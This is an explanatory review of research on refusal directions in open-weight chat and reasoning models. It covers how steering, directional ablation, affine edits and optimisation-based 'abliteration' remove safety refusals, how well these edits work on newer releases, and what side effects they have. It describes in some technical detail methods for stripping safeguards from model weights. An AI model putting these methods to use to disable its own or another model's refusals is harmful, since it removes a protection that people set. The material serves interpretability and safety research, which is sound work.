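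In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B questions about its system prompt, which it already declined to answer, and added to its activations a direction computed from harmful requests. Safety phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the direction mainly changed how it refused. The experiment used only ten prompts at each steering strength.

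Deleting a direction reveals larger differences between kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues deleted a single direction derived from safety prompts, then gave each model 47 requests of each kind. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models still refused for seven of the kinds.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
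| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| General safety concerns | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |

Deleting the safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in place for most types of non-safety refusal, but far fewer for incomplete requests on Llama and Qwen. The researchers chose requests that Gemma had refused and reused them for the other models, so some of the apparent drop on Llama and Qwen may come from requests those models would have answered anyway. Llama's 43% also shows that a safety direction does not necessarily account for all safety refusals.

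### A shared core with specialised features

Joad and colleagues explain these results with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. For each activation it uses only a few entries:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary and $z_j$ is its strength. The dictionary's entries are called features, and researchers hope each corresponds to something recognisable. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features increased refusal, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

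Joad and colleagues then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind of refusal. At a middle layer of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. They conclude that all kinds of refusal use a common core, plus features specific to a style or subject. The specialised features include some for requests to transcribe audio and others for requests to write harassment.

A small model shows how a shared core could produce the earlier results. Let the direction for kind $i$ be $c + s_i$, where $c$ is the core, $s_i$ is specific to that kind, and all these vectors have length one and are at right angles. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of

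$$\frac{(c+s_1)\cdot(c+s_2)}{\lVert c+s_1\rVert\,\lVert c+s_2\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

which is in the middle of the typical range. Adding either direction adds the same core, so the model refuses in both cases, while the specific part can change the wording. Deletion transfers less well. Removing the direction $c + s_1$ from an activation $c + s_2$ gives

$$(c+s_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(c+s_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2$$

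Half of the core $c$ remains, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. Deleting the average of all 11 directions would remove the core completely, because averaging preserves $c$ and shrinks the part specific to each direction.

The measurements fit this prediction only in part. On a test pool covering all 11 kinds, none of the individual directions reversed more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports in its main results that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. According to the appendix, however, the Gemma and Llama figures come from the best of five samples of short questions that the models had refused crisply, and the Qwen figure comes from a sample of a single dataset. Simple mixtures of all 11 kinds reversed an average of 46% on Gemma, 38% on Llama and 35% on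 Qwen.

Results depended on which prompts were used to estimate the direction, even within one dataset. On Gemma, deleting the direction estimated from one sample of WildGuardMix reversed 2% of refusals, while deleting the direction from another sample reversed 76%. If deleting a direction doesn't stop a model from refusing, the cause may therefore be a poor estimate of the direction rather than another mechanism.

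The size of the shared core is also uncertain. The paper reports that 893 features appear in all 11 lists at the middle layer, but that is impossible if two of those lists share only 767. Each list has 1,000 features, but steering worked best with about ten, and the researchers found that lower-ranked features added noise. The meanings of features are also unstable. GPT-4, which labelled them, described one feature as relating to harmful public messages in one set of examples and to unsupported media requests in another.

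Deleting selected features gives more direct evidence for specialised features. Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features associated with harmful requests from Gemma 2 9B, and its refusal rate on those requests fell from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every question about its system prompt. When they removed 250 features associated with system-prompt questions, refusals of those questions fell to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Each test used no more than 20 prompts per category.

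### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such mismatches to compare what the activations encode at the end of the instruction and at the end of the chat template. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal may form at those tokens.

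When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

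Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

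These opposite effects show that the two directions are not interchangeable. The researchers also conclude that the refusal direction does not alter the model's judgement of harm, but the test is less clear evidence for this because "No" is also a word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer for a bomb-making request from "Certainly" to "No". The direction more likely raised the probability of the word "No" than led the model to represent bomb-making as harmless. In the comments on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may be shallow and directly elicit words of refusal.

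Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This is compatible with the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues found, because the least similar pairs mostly involve refusals unrelated to safety. Their directions for hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another.

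### Why the zero point matters

Directional ablation assumes that zero is the normal level along the refusal direction when a model is not refusing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, argues that the normal level has to be measured. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant sets the level that counts as no refusal. With the average harmless activation $\nu$, the difference of averages $d$ and the unit direction $r$, the corrected edit is

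$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x) + r\,(r\cdot \nu) + \alpha d$$

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third restores the average harmless component, and the last moves the activation towards the harmful average. Whatever the prompt, setting $\alpha$ to 0 should prevent refusal, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 should cause refusal.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, ablation moved both the harmless average, $(1, 1)$, and the harmful average, $(4, 5)$, to $(0.16, -0.12)$. The affine edit with $\alpha = 0$ instead leaves the harmless average in place and moves the harmful average to $(1, 1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, both end up at $(4, 5)$.

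Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open-weight models. The benefit was clearest in a chat model based on RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablation turned its output into gibberish, while the affine edit produced coherent compliance. Control was still imperfect with the affine edit, since Llama 3 8B responded most consistently when $\alpha$ was about −0.5 or 1.5 rather than 0 or 1.

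The affine account still uses a single direction, and differs only in where along that direction it sets the activation. On this account, if removing a direction makes a model incoherent, the reason may be that the activation was left at an abnormal level, rather than that more directions need to be removed.

### What "single direction" can still mean

The number of directions a model uses to represent refusal can differ from the number needed to control it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured the number needed for control. They added and deleted sets of one, two, three and five directions to find when more directions stopped improving control. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Different extraction methods also produced distinct directions that worked about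 equally well.

When the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, including a harmless question about nuclear fission, even five directions did not reliably control this behaviour, although a different way of finding the directions might have done better. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations vary along more dimensions for mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This suggests that deleting only a few directions could miss part of the cause of mistaken refusals.

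Edits to different neurons can also have the same effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which neurons to edit to make a model refuse. Both edits worked, although only 3% to 6% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. So even when an edit controls refusal, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

One direction is not always enough, even just to control refusal. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the direction at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A direction averaged over the model's written reasoning stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. This could mean refusal is spread across several directions in this model. The affine correction would be a useful check, since it also fixed incoherent output in the RWKV model.

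In many of the transformers studied so far, deleting one well-chosen direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it causes refusals. A single direction is therefore still enough to control refusal of these requests, although it doesn't capture everything the models represent about refusal. As Young points out, a richer representation doesn't mean that an attacker must delete more directions, and each extra deletion removes some of the model's capacity.

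## Does the edit still work on newer models?

The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited all date from 2024 or earlier. Editing still removes most refusals from newer open-weight models, although some releases resist particular kinds of edit. The most direct evidence is Young's comparison of ten models released between June 2024 and August 2026. Before editing, they refused between 56% and 90% of the harmful test prompts. For every model, at least one edit lowered the refusal rate to below 27%.

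### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young tested a claim by the developer of a recent editing method that deleting a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young paired an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral). These eight models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. A fifth pair is two smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

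Young tested two kinds of edit. Direction-based edits estimate one or more refusal directions and remove them from the weights, as in the original method. The optimisation-based edit adjusts selected weight matrices, without estimating a direction, until their outputs for harmful prompts resemble their outputs for harmless ones, with a penalty for changing the harmless outputs. This edit might still remove refusal if newer models spread it over many directions. Young applied three direction-based edits to each larger model, four to each small one, and the optimisation-based edit to all ten.

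For each edit, an automated search tried 100 variants, discarded those that changed the model's first token on harmless prompts by more than a fixed amount, and kept the one with the fewest refusals on a development set of 100 harmful prompts. Young then tested that variant on a separate set of 972 harmful prompts. WildGuard, a language model that classifies answers, labelled each response as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the older and then the newer model of each pair refused, with results averaged across the direction-based edits.

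| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 77, 90 | 31, 42 | 6, 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88, 89 | 61, 66 | 27, 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83, 84 | 21, 58 | 13, 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56, 74 | 14, 13 | 5, 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 72, 88 | 25, 42 | 5, 19 |

None of the four main pairs fits Young's prediction that every edit would leave more refusal on the newer model. Compared with the older model, the newer one kept from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more after direction-based edits, and from 26 points less to 34 points more after the optimisation-based edit.

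The OLMo pair matches the developer's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often. Direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer model, while the optimisation-based edit worked about as well on both. In the larger Qwen pair, the optimisation-based edit lost more of its effect than the direction-based edits did.

Some of the increases may only reflect higher refusal rates before any edit. Qwen 3.8 refused 13 points more than its predecessor before any edit and 11 points more after the direction-based edits. Mistral Small 3.2 started 18 points above its predecessor and ended level with it, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. The two OLMo models started within a point of each other, so a difference in starting points can't explain the OLMo result.

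### How much could chance explain?

The search involves random choices, and Young ran it only once for each edit of the eight larger models. To estimate how much the results vary between runs, Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.2. The optimisation-based edit left 14 points more refusal on the newer small model with the first seed, but this difference disappeared with the second.

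If $d_i$ is the change between the two runs of search $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

With $n = 10$, Young obtained a $\sigma$ of 9.2 points. The difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of one run, so the difference between an older and a newer model, each edited once, has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or 12.9 points. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 20 points.

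Averaging three direction-based edits reduces this to $\sigma\sqrt{2/3}$, about 7.5 points. The 95% interval for the OLMo increase of 37 points is therefore 22 to 52 points. The optimisation-based results are not averaged in this way, and their intervals are very wide, at 9 to 60 points for the increase in the larger Qwen pair and 0.5 to 52 points for the decrease in Gemma.

This calculation assumes that results vary by the same number of points at every level of refusal. That can't be quite right, since a model that refuses 1% of prompts has little room to vary downwards. Young's alternative lets the variation depend on the refusal rate $p$:

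$$\sigma(p) = 0.83\,p(1-p)$$

A model that refuses half the prompts would then vary by about 21 points, and one that refuses 5% by about 4. Of the changes between older and newer models, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits is distinguishable from zero under both assumptions. Even that increase could be due to chance if the true variation is at the upper end of the range consistent with the ten repeats under the second assumption. Both calculations use an estimate of variation from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may vary more or less.

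The results also depend on the test prompts. Of Young's 972 prompts, 772 came from four public collections and 200 from Young's own bank of requests for malicious code. In the Gemma pair, refusal after direction-based edits rose by 5 points on average, but it rose by 49 points on the code requests and fell by 7 on the public prompts. In the OLMo pair, it rose by 45 points on the public prompts and by 5 on the code requests. All four public collections appeared before the oldest of the ten models, so developers could have used them in safety training.

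### What refusal under a fixed budget measures

The percentages in the table show how much refusal remained after one modest search. On the larger models, a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. Someone who spent more time or accepted more side effects could probably remove more refusal, so the percentages are upper limits on how much would remain after a determined attempt.

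Young also tested eight edited models that other people had already published, based on five of the ten original models. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. On Qwen 3.8 27B, the published edit that refused least had a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. On Olmo 3.1 32B, which had resisted direction-based edits under Young's budget, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These four models had moved further from the originals in how they answered harmless prompts, but their average ability scores stayed within a point.

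Some of the edited models' answers were not harmful. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request, classified 75% of the larger edited models' non-refusals as harmful. WildGuard, used for the same check, classified 56% as harmful.

Measurements of refusal are also uncertain. The search detected refusals using a list of 33 phrases, and Young expected such a list to miss refusals that WildGuard would catch. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the part the search checks, the two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in both directions. On whole answers, the phrase list gave a refusal rate 8 points higher than WildGuard's, largely because edited models often comply and then add a warning that contains one of the phrases.

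Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Between the phrase list and WildGuard, it was 0.73 on the unedited models but only 0.39 on the edited ones, so editing a model makes it harder to tell whether the edit worked. Agreement between WildGuard and a second language model used as a judge was much higher, at 0.82 on the edited models. However, nobody checked the labels by hand, and two models can make the same mistakes. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer and share some training data, but the OLMo increase does not depend on that link, since it was 32 points when measured with the second judge.

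The edits had little effect on the models' abilities in the five tests Young used, which cover academic knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. The average change across the tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Individual scores sometimes fell further. For example, OLMo 2's score on one programming test fell 13 points after the optimisation-based edit.

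The search's limit on changes to the first token did not predict these losses. A better guide was a measure that covers whole answers. Young took the original model's answers $y$ to 350 harmless prompts and averaged, over all their tokens, the drop in log-probability under the edited model:

$$\log p_{\text{original}}(y) - \log p_{\text{edited}}(y)$$

This measure correlated at −0.48 with the change in ability, compared with −0.03 for the first-token measure. An edit can leave the start of an answer almost unchanged and still disturb the rest.

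### Models that reason before they answer

Young switched off reasoning in all the models. Many newer models normally write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so whether they refuse can be determined at more than one point. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised in 2026), studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. Compliance varied much less among answers that followed the same chain than among all the answers to a prompt, so whether a model would refuse was not always determined by the end of the prompt.

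The point at which it became settled whether a model would comply differed between models. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the opening sentence settled it on some prompts. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training includes reasoning about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually.

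Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed each refusal direction as the difference in average activations between prompts the model refused and prompts it accepted. They took one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of 487 test prompts that each model refused before and after they deleted each direction. An average compliance score below 0.4 counts as a refusal.

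| Model | Unedited | End-of-prompt direction deleted | Chain-of-thought direction deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

In these figures, deletion works almost as well as it did on earlier chat models, but the test prompts include many borderline requests that some of the models would have answered without the edit. Deletion was less reliable on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, where Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B had average compliance scores of only 0.50 to 0.60 out of 1. The researchers also chose which layer's direction to delete by trying the options on a small part of the test set, which probably inflates the results slightly.

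Deletion had worse side effects than in Young's study. When the researchers deleted the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, 40% of its attempts at the 24 prompts never produced a finished answer, compared with 2% before. Some attempts got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. Deleting the chain-of-thought direction typically lowered the four models' scores on difficult tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of their original value. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

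Reasoning may not fully explain that loss. Young's search rejected any edit that changed harmless behaviour too much at the first token, while Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted the full direction at every layer. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used harder tests, and small errors have more chance to accumulate over a long chain of thought. A fair comparison would apply the same edit to one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

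Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B also conflict with those in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, where neither kind of direction produced reliable, coherent compliance. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, only 4% of attempts at the 24 prompts were unfinished with the chain-of-thought direction. The two studies may have estimated the direction differently.

### Refusals when a model uses tools

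Newer models also increasingly act through tools, such as functions that send an email or search a database. To refuse in that setting, a model must avoid issuing the harmful command. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks both without tools, where the models replied in ordinary prose, and with suitable tools and an instruction to use them.

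All eight models refused less often with tools than in conversation. The drop ranged from 16 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84 for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94% of the tasks in conversation and 10% with tools. Part of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the researchers told the model to answer in prose. The activations still distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones in both settings, but with tools the signal of harm had to be stronger before the model refused.

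Rodríguez and colleagues next weakened refusal by degrees. They used a version of directional ablation with an adjustable strength $\lambda$:

$$x' = x - \lambda\, r\,(r \cdot x)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the edit is ordinary ablation, and smaller values remove only part of the component. The researchers tested tasks that the unedited model refused both in conversation and when using tools, and they excluded strengths at which the model could no longer carry out harmless tasks. In every model where both kinds of refusal failed within the remaining range, refusals in tool use failed at a lower strength than refusals in conversation.

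This could happen if the model needs a stronger refusal signal to refuse with tools than in conversation, so that a smaller reduction in the signal stops it from refusing with tools. Suppose a task produces a refusal signal of 6, and the model refuses in conversation when the signal exceeds 2 but refuses with tools only when it exceeds 5. Ablation at strength $\lambda$ leaves a signal of $6(1-\lambda)$. The model stops refusing with tools once $\lambda$ reaches 1/6, but it keeps refusing in conversation until $\lambda$ reaches 2/3.

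Rodríguez and colleagues call this experiment only suggestive, because the direction they deleted may have matched the refusals in one setting better than those in the other. They also tested compliance differently in the two settings, using a judge for prose and a check for the relevant commands for tool use. If the pattern does hold, Young's figures, which come only from conversation, overstate how much an edited model would refuse when it works with tools.

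### Why some releases resist

Differences in safety training are one possible reason for the OLMo result. Young cites work by Labunets in which training a small OLMo 2 model on refusals with more varied openings spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove by deleting one direction. This would fit Olmo 3.1, where the optimisation-based edit succeeded and direction-based edits left most refusals in place. But Young did not measure how many dimensions refusal occupies in either OLMo model. The two classes of edit also differ in how much of each matrix they can change, so the success of the optimisation-based edit does not show that the direction-based edits failed because they removed too few directions.

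Safety training can also change refusal without spreading it across many dimensions. In another study that Young cites, Lan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against attacks, and its refusal signal moved to an earlier layer but still occupied few dimensions. Some developers train models specifically to keep refusing after someone deletes the refusal direction.

Architecture can weaken an edit for reasons unrelated to safety. Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating the activations only if each component adds its output directly to the residual stream. The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's study first normalise that output and multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. Take the toy direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an edited output of $(4, -3)$, which has no component along $r$. With gains of 1 and 2, the output becomes $(4, -6)$, and

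$$r \cdot (4, -6) = 0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 6 = -2.4$$

The edited component is writing along the refusal direction again, so the edit is incomplete.

Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this effect. Refusal fell by a further 3 to 20 points on the four models, and by more on the newer model of each pair. The leak is therefore real, but it explains little of the OLMo result, because the gap between the two OLMo models for this edit narrowed only from 61 points to 57. On Gemma 4, where the correction removed the most refusal, average ability also fell by 21 points, so part of the drop in refusal may come from the corrected edit doing more general damage to the model. Qwen 3.8 has a different architectural feature, a mechanism that replaces ordinary attention in most layers and carries a running internal state. Young suggests that this state might hold information about refusal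 that isn't visible in the residual stream, but no one has tested that.

Later layers might also compensate for the edit. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one component of a language model, later components partly took over its effect. A model that compensates strongly would keep more of its refusals after the same edit. Young did not measure compensation. Olmo 3.1 resisted only one of the two classes of edit, whereas compensation might be expected to protect against both. This is only weak evidence against compensation, because the optimisation-based edit makes larger changes to each matrix and may leave later layers less to compensate with.

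The last possibility is that the edit removed the wrong direction, which seems to have happened in Young's clearest failure. One direction-based edit left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90% of the prompts, about the same as before. In the search, refusals became less common only in variants that exceeded the limit on first-token changes at least thirtyfold, and those variants had little in common with the original model. The optimisation-based edit left the same model refusing less than 1% of the prompts, so Gemma 4's refusal was easy to remove and the failed edit had missed it.

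Researchers have traced similar failures on Gemma 3 to a few coordinates with enormous values. Suppose the real difference between harmful and harmless prompts is $(3, 4)$ in the first two coordinates, and a third coordinate has values in the thousands. If the third coordinate's average happens to differ by 50 between the two lists of prompts, the difference of averages is $(3, 4, 50)$. Scaled to length one, this vector points almost entirely along the third coordinate. Deleting that direction from the activations leaves about 99% of the real difference in place and removes nearly everything the model stores in the third coordinate. A weak edit would barely affect refusal and a strong one would severely damage the model, which is the pattern Young saw.

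Young could not confirm this cause. Gemma 4 has some unusually large gains, which can amplify such coordinates, but they are more common in Gemma 2, where the same kind of edit had some effect. An auditor who tried only that edit would have judged Gemma 4 highly resistant. Young recommends testing a model with at least one edit from each class, at least two random seeds, and prompts from more than one source.

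## What else changes in a model when its refusal is removed?

Removing refusal usually has little effect on a model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but some edits lower them substantially. These tests can also miss changes in how a model makes judgements. The edit does not add any skill, so an edited model attempts tasks it used to decline but succeeds only as often as its existing abilities allow.

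### Ability scores in the original study

Arditi and colleagues tested their models before and after weight orthogonalisation on MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K and from 61.8 to 59.5 on TruthfulQA. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K changed by at most 1.5 points, rising about as often as they fell. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every model's scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of its original scores.

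TruthfulQA is the exception, because accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. A drop of that size in any one model could be chance, but if the edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all five would fall only about 3% of the time.

The edited models did slightly worse on a test of telling common falsehoods from the truth. The researchers attribute this to the test's closeness to subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, so an edit aimed at refusal might well affect the answers. Yang and colleagues saw the same drop in 2023 after removing refusal by further training, which suggests that the drop comes with the loss of refusal rather than with this particular edit.

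These scores are weak evidence of how the edited models behave in conversation, because Arditi and colleagues followed the settings of a public leaderboard, which left out the chat template. Models refuse far less without the template's closing tokens, so such a test may also miss side effects of removing refusal. Arditi and colleagues considered every measure they used flawed in some way. In preliminary experiments, they saw no sign that the edit changed a model's personality in conversation or its behaviour outside refusal.

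### Why some edits cost more than others

The original study used a single method, and people have since developed many variants. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, December 2025) compared several of them on 16 chat models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Some estimate a direction and edit the weights in one pass. Another automatically searches many versions of the edit for one that removes refusals while changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as little as possible.

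Only three models have scores both before and after editing. The table shows their percentage accuracy on GSM8K, with the two one-pass methods labelled A and B.

| Model | Unedited | Search-based edit | One-pass edit A | One-pass edit B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The changes range from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both in Yi. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the gain but not the loss. The loss is 26.5% of Yi's original score, far less than the 92% that Nikolić and colleagues measured for the most damaging jailbreak in their mathematics tests. On MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the average loss was below one point for every method.

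Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the model. The results for Yi don't settle this. If removing refusal always damaged mathematics, both one-pass edits should have damaged Yi's, and neither did. But Young reports refusal rates only for the search-based edit, after which Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests. The one-pass edits may have left Yi's mathematics intact because they removed less refusal.

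Another explanation is that a calculation with many steps fails if any one of them goes wrong. This doesn't require any shared parts. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98. It then solves $0.98^8$, or 85%, of such problems. If an edit lowers the probability to 0.95, the model solves only $0.95^8$, or 66%. Its score falls by 19 points, whereas it would fall by only three on multiple-choice questions that need one step.

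The search was designed to limit side effects, but it did not prevent this damage. It measured side effects by comparing the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to each possible first token of a response to harmless prompts. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Mistral had a higher divergence than Yi (0.32 against 0.25) but lost almost no accuracy, while DeepSeek had the lowest divergence (0.04) and lost 4.5 points.

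The comparison can't show which class of method does less damage for the same amount of refusal removed. It also includes only one run of each edit, and a single model, Yi, accounts for most of the difference between the averages. Young used search-based edits throughout the later comparison of ten older and newer models. The average change in ability there ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, so a large loss is not typical of search-based edits.

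That later comparison also found that 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals did, a side effect many users would welcome. The exception was the failed edit of Gemma 4, which had also left its refusals of harmful prompts in place. Other trained tendencies can survive the edit. Young cites work by Ko in which abliteration removed a model's refusals but not a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script of the text.

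### A change in judgement where there was nothing to refuse

Ability tests have right answers, so they are a poor measure of which way a model leans when the evidence is unclear. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) measured this with stock forecasts. Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund in which language models discuss companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. A model playing the fund's research director read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming period.

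Predicting weekly stock movements is a good test of inclination because the movements are close to a coin flip. No model can do well through skill, so if two models read the same evidence and their predictions consistently differ, the difference reflects their inclinations. The task also gives a model no reason to refuse.

Fafuła used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3 30B, and an abliterated copy of each from the same publisher. Each of the four models made five forecasts for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks between March and July 2026. All four received the same reports, debates and prompt. No model refused to make any of the 21,600 forecasts (5,400 per model).

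The model had to give a forecast, its confidence from 0 to 1, and one sentence of honest criticism of its own decision. The table shows how the edited copies differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecasts of a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
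| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. The 95% intervals for the difference run from 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The market was the same for the original and edited models, so a rising market doesn't explain the difference. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

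The extra optimism did not make the forecasts better. For large companies, the edited Gemma's bets gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original model's bets averaged close to zero in both. A model that bets on rises more often will do better in a rising market and worse in a falling one, even if it has no skill at picking stocks.

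Qwen's stated confidence rose clearly after its refusal was removed, while Gemma's average fell by less than one hundredth of the scale. However, the share of Gemma's forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Gemma did not become less decisive, since between 91% and 95% of repeated forecasts for the same stock and week agreed in all four models.

A general decline in performance is an unlikely explanation. Every answer followed the required format, and Qwen did equally well before and after the edit on Fafuła's checks of how fully it followed the instructions. Gemma did worse on one of these checks. When asked to name an event that would reverse its decision, it gave a specific price or level in 85% of its answers after the edit, down from 95%.

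Fafuła argues that the shifts are collateral damage, and that the edited models are not simply speaking more freely. The first argument is that the original models refused nothing, so the edit had no refusals to remove. But directional ablation also changes activations on harmless prompts, because their level along the refusal direction is often not zero. If a moderate level makes a model cautious without making it refuse, deleting the direction would make its forecasts bolder. The second argument is that if the edit let models speak more freely, both families should have become more confident, and Gemma did not. Since Gemma's average barely moved, this is only weak evidence that the models are not speaking more freely.

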